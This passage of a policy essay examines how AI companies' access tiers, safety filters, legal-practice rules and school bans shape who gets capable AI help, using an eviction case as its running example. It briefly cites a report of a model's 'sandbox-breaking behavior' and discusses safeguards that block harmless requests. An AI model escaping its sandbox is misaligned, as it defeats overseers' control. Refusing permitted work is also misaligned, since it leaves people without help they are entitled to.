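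These suits are a reason for strict safeguards when a user is in danger, and for special rules for children, such as New York's. They are little help in deciding whether a chatbot should explain an eviction notice, and they don't show how often chatbots make a crisis worse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that in a given week 0.15 percent of its users, or more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may have stayed alive because of a chatbot's reply, but those cases wouldn't lead to lawsuits.

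The harms that reach court are also not typical of those users suffer. Lawyers favor large injury claims, as in Arizona, while a tenant who loses a $2,000 deposit because of a chatbot's mistake would find that suing costs more than the claim is worth. Such losses would rarely appear in the record even if they were common.

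## Company access rules and the concentration of capability

AI companies can also limit help by deciding who may use their strongest models, and with which safeguards. If the safeguards apply to the public version of a model but not to the version for approved organizations, only organizations that already have credentials, staff and money get the full capability. They may use it to get further ahead of everyone else.

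Safety rules are only one of three causes of unequal access. Suppose Rosa's landlord gets a better answer about her eviction than she does. Her chatbot may have withheld something that its maker lets approved users see. She may be using a free model while the landlord pays for a stronger one. Or the landlord's lawyer may have a legal database search tool sold only to law firms. Loosening a safety rule would give Rosa the withheld answer, but she would still lack the stronger model and a legal database that tenants can use.

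### Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it describes as the same underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable is for the public and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access.

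Fable blocks high-risk security work, such as penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), and most biology research tasks. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that an older model answers these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The user may therefore get a weaker answer rather than a refusal.

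The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly outside the blocked subjects. On a test of scientific research tasks reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most everyday work, scored 58.7 percent. The safeguards lowered the score by less than one point, compared with about 16 points for using the less capable model.

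Price keeps more people from Fable than the safeguards do. Anthropic describes Fable as available to all users, but in the Claude app it requires a paid plan. Developers who build on it pay $8 per million tokens (pieces of words) they send and $40 per million the model produces. If Rosa's lease, letters and questions came to 20,000 tokens, and the model's reasoning and answer to 10,000, her case would cost 56 cents. A legal aid society could answer 10,000 such tenants for $5,600, not counting staff or insurance. Rosa might not be able to afford a monthly subscription, but the cost of running the model would not stop the society from offering it to her.

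Most people probably seldom trigger the safeguards. On the earlier Fable 5, they affected fewer than 5 percent of sessions, though they sometimes caught harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In August 2026 the company cut that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1. These are the company's own averages, and they don't show who gets blocked. A toxicology student may trigger a safeguard every day even if a tenant never does.

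The exclusive period can also be short. Anthropic first let only a handful of organizations use a model of this class, because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. It released Fable 5 to the public less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### Who can qualify

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programs that relax the safeguards for verified security workers. The table shows who can apply and what they get.

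| Program | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations with a paid plan | Defensive work, such as analyzing malicious software |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized attacks to test a system's defenses |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
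| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on earlier models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to specialized security models |

Anthropic's announcement invites only organizations to apply for Mythos, but the company's detailed rules also let individuals apply. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, a freelance researcher with a subscription and a government photo ID can apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2, and should hear back within two days. Nobody needs approval for everyday tasks such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

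The higher tiers favor established organizations. A company's own testing team must show that the company has a serious security program, such as an outside audit or a program that has paid people to report flaws for at least a year. The company must also run background checks and control its employees' devices. A small testing firm can qualify without an audit if it registered at least a year ago and has two certified testers. These requirements are a reasonable way to keep out criminals, but a large company will usually meet them already, while a new firm has to pay to meet them before it has many clients.

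In April 2026, OpenAI presented identity checks as a fairer way to share cyber tools. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and rejected the idea that the company should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted this with Anthropic's approach.

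By November 2026 the contrast had partly reversed. An individual can apply to OpenAI only for Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's newest top model. On the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, someone with Blue approval can get fewer refusals if their employer has Red approval, but not if they work alone. The person has passed the same check in both cases, so the extra capability comes from the employer. This is the clearest example of the concern in either company's rules. OpenAI warns, however, that buying its services doesn't guarantee approval.

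In April 2025 Google also offered Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental cybersecurity model, free to selected organizations, institutions, professionals and charities for research. Free access removes the price barrier, but Google still decides who can use the model.

Access is narrower in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and applicants must ask their account representative for a form. A patient group studying its members' rare disease probably has no account representative. Any researcher can apply for Anthropic's grants, which make its models cheaper and include up to $50,000 in credits per project. But its team plan for scientists requires a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution (Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*).

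Some people can benefit from Mythos without qualifying for direct access. Since August 2026, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run it through Claude Security, a product that scans their code and suggests fixes. Security companies are also building it into their own products. The customer gets a list of fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives this limit as the reason for offering the results more widely than the model itself.

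This arrangement could help organizations that serve poor people. A legal aid society that keeps immigration records has good reason to fear a break-in, but it may have no security staff who could use Mythos directly. It would benefit more from a service that finds and fixes flaws in its systems. Anthropic's rules allow approved security firms to do this for clients if the firms get separate permission. If the society can't afford the service, the remaining barrier is price, which relaxing Fable's safeguards would not remove.

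### What the public gains from the limits

People who never use Mythos can still benefit from it. Mozilla has worked with Anthropic to find security flaws in Firefox, its free web browser. According to Pogorelec, a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in finding flaws. That praise comes from an Anthropic partner, but each flaw Mozilla fixes makes Firefox safer for a tenant with an old laptop as well as for a bank.

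Anthropic's choice of early users also helps spread the benefits. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the planned expansion gives priority to essential infrastructure, safety testers and maintainers of critical open-source software. Open-source software is shared code that anyone may use, and volunteers often maintain it. In August 2026 Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

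Limits on the public version matter because the worst misuse would hurt people who had no part in it. A biological weapon could kill people at every income level. If criminals shut down a county hospital's computers, a patient with a car and good insurance could go to another hospital more easily than someone with neither. Fraud may also hurt poor people most, since losing $300 can leave them unable to pay the rent. But many frauds need only a persuasive message, so safeguards against hacking would prevent just some of them.

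Most consumers also give up very little. Rosa doesn't need to write software that breaks into computers or to design a virus, so a rule that withholds these abilities can leave her better off even though a large company gets an exemption. But she needs to know which legal defense to raise, and withholding that information would not protect anyone from an epidemic or a cyberattack. The argument for Fable's safeguards is therefore a weak reason to limit legal advice.

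### Lawyers' and doctors' products

Professionals can lawfully get more from AI than consumers can. A lawyer may use any AI to draft a tenant's filing because the lawyer takes responsibility for it. If the tenant asks an AI for the same draft, rules against the unauthorized practice of law and OpenAI's usage policy may prevent her from getting it.

General models often give consumers legal advice despite the rules, so the answers that consumers and lawyers get differ less than the rules for each group do. The lawyer's larger advantages are better sources and the ability to check them. The landlord's lawyer can use a research tool such as Vincent AI and look up a doubtful case in minutes, and also knows which facts to give the model.

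Even general models often give clinicians more information than they give patients about the same condition, and products for clinicians can exclude patients altogether. OpenEvidence, a medical search service, has been free to verified American clinicians, so access can depend on a license even when the product is free. Patients can benefit from such a product only if they have a doctor who uses it.

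Better AI for lawyers will probably help clients most when their cases already attract lawyers. Bibas writes that the American legal system works for big disputes, such as those worth $50,000 or more, because lawyers take them for a share of the winnings. Most disputes are smaller. A lawyer paid this way would probably not take Rosa's $2,000 claim, even if AI halved the hours it required.

Products built for people without lawyers could narrow this gap, and some already exist, according to the Federalist Society's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Access to Justice*. But *A Research Agenda for Justice Technology* (2026) surveyed research on legal technology and found many studies of design and access, but little rigorous evidence on whether the tools work for the people they are meant to serve. If lawyers' products are carefully tested and tenants' products aren't, tenants could have less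 reason than lawyers to trust their AI tools, even if both groups have equal access.

### Exclusion from AI and confinement to it

*Access to A.I. Justice* (Simshaw, 2022) describes two opposite ways AI could leave poor people with worse legal help. They might get only cheap, inferior software while richer people keep human lawyers, or the best AI might be so expensive that only large law firms and their wealthy clients could use it. The paper also considers a third outcome, in which AI falls short of expectations and people who can't afford legal help today still go without it.

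Simshaw was writing before ChatGPT, when it looked more likely than it does now that large firms would pull further ahead and that the small firms serving ordinary clients would close. Large firms could hire technical staff and buy systems that fit their work, while small firms had to make do with general products. Since then, strong general models have become available for a monthly fee. Legal aid organizations are also adopting AI at twice the rate of the rest of the profession, according to *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* (Glover, 2025). This figure doesn't show whether their tools are as good as a large firm's, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only rich firms can use AI.

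The more serious worry now is that some people will be left with only AI. A legal aid office might use software at intake to decide who sees a lawyer and who gets a self-help program. Politicians might cite the program as a reason to spend less on lawyers. People who got bad advice might not notice, because they know little about the law or the software. The Arizona eviction website's failure to help tenants is a reason for caution.

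Restricting AI advice would not solve this problem, because it would not add any lawyers. Simshaw cites a 2021 count of 10,479 civil legal aid lawyers in the United States, just over one for every 10,000 people with incomes below twice the poverty line. Publicly funding lawyers for the cases that most need them, such as evictions from subsidized housing, would address confinement directly, whether or not chatbots could give advice. A legislature can therefore consistently worry about both exclusion and confinement.

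Simshaw proposes to "calibrate" legal AI by deciding how much to rely on it according to the person, the legal issue and the procedure. An anxious tenant with a subsidized lease and a hearing tomorrow might need a lawyer, while a confident one who wants a deposit back might need only a draft letter. Calibration takes a combination of legal and technical expertise that many legal aid offices lack. Simshaw therefore recommends changes such as regulatory sandboxes, in which lawyers and technology companies can test tools that current rules forbid. Utah already had a sandbox when Simshaw wrote, but it has attracted little of the technology its regulators hoped for.

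*A Bridge or Substitute for Justice*, published by the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession in autumn 2026, examines the same choice. It begins with Gerald Abila, whose Kampala-based organization, BarefootLaw, brings legal help to remote parts of Uganda, and argues that AI for access to justice requires regulation and governance as well as innovation. Where the nearest lawyer is hours away, an AI tool is unlikely to replace one, but it can still serve people badly if it cannot refer serious cases to a human.

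### School bans in New York City and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest American school districts announced bans on students' use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

A school district controls its classrooms and devices but has little power over what pupils do at home. A child whose parents pay for a chatbot can use it in the evening, and a child with a private tutor may not need one. A child whose only computer belongs to the school may lose access altogether. The bans are therefore likely to affect poorer pupils' use of AI more than richer pupils'.

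Whether a ban hurts poorer children depends on how they would have used chatbots. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* describes a Stanford review that found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A ban could widen the gap in what pupils learn if richer children use chatbots at home as tutors, but it might protect poorer children from a bad habit if richer children use them to write their essays.

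Researchers could use New York's rule to find out, because it covers eighth graders but not ninth graders. They could check whether the gap in test scores between pupils with and without a computer at home changes more in eighth grade than in ninth after the ban. They would have to account for high school teachers who impose their own bans.

### Open-weight models as an alternative

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce the power of any one company's access rules. The best of them come from Chinese companies and trail the strongest closed models by only months. They are also a real alternative for legal questions, since the open-weight DeepSeek R1 gave legal advice more often than any other model in Escher and colleagues' audit.

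A delay of a few months makes little difference to Rosa, because a model that could handle her case in the spring can still handle it in the fall. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but she could use one through a free or cheap website. However, a model that refuses less is not necessarily more accurate, and she would have to know such sites exist. People who follow AI closely will find these sites first, so open-weight models weaken the restrictions more for them than for a tenant who has only ever used ChatGPT.

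A few months matter a great deal in cybersecurity because defenders need to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic says it gave selected organizations early access so that they could repair their software before criminals got similar models. This head start lasts only until anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model, after which keeping the closed model from honest users protects nobody.

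Closed models catch up with restricted ones too. In Anthropic's test of finding known security flaws, the everyday model Opus 5.5 found 81.3 percent with its safeguards off, while the restricted model Mythos 5.1 found 78.3 percent. By then, Mythos 5.2 had reached 89.6 percent. Approved users may therefore always be ahead, even though each restricted ability soon appears in ordinary models. Because ordinary models catch up, companies should review each safeguard regularly instead of assuming that what was dangerous last year still is.

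### Where the concern applies

The concern is strongest when people with full access are opponents of those without it. If companies gave complete legal answers only to verified lawyers, Rosa's landlord would gain at her expense. UPL rules already partly have this effect, because they restrict her assistant but not the one her landlord's lawyer uses. By contrast, a hospital that gets a better security tool doesn't harm its patients and may protect their records.

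Access rules also disadvantage people who have a good use for a withheld ability but no institution behind them. An independent security researcher can't get OpenAI's newest models on the same terms as a company's employees, and a patients' group may have no way to apply for fuller biology access. Without dropping their safeguards, companies could reduce this problem by verifying more individuals, as Anthropic does for defensive work, or by letting universities and charities vouch for them.

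The concern that access rules concentrate capability does not apply to a ban on fake credentials or an age limit on companion chatbots, because neither exempts richer adults. It also fits poorly where price is the obstacle. For example, people on Anthropic's free plan still couldn't use Fable if the company removed all its safeguards.
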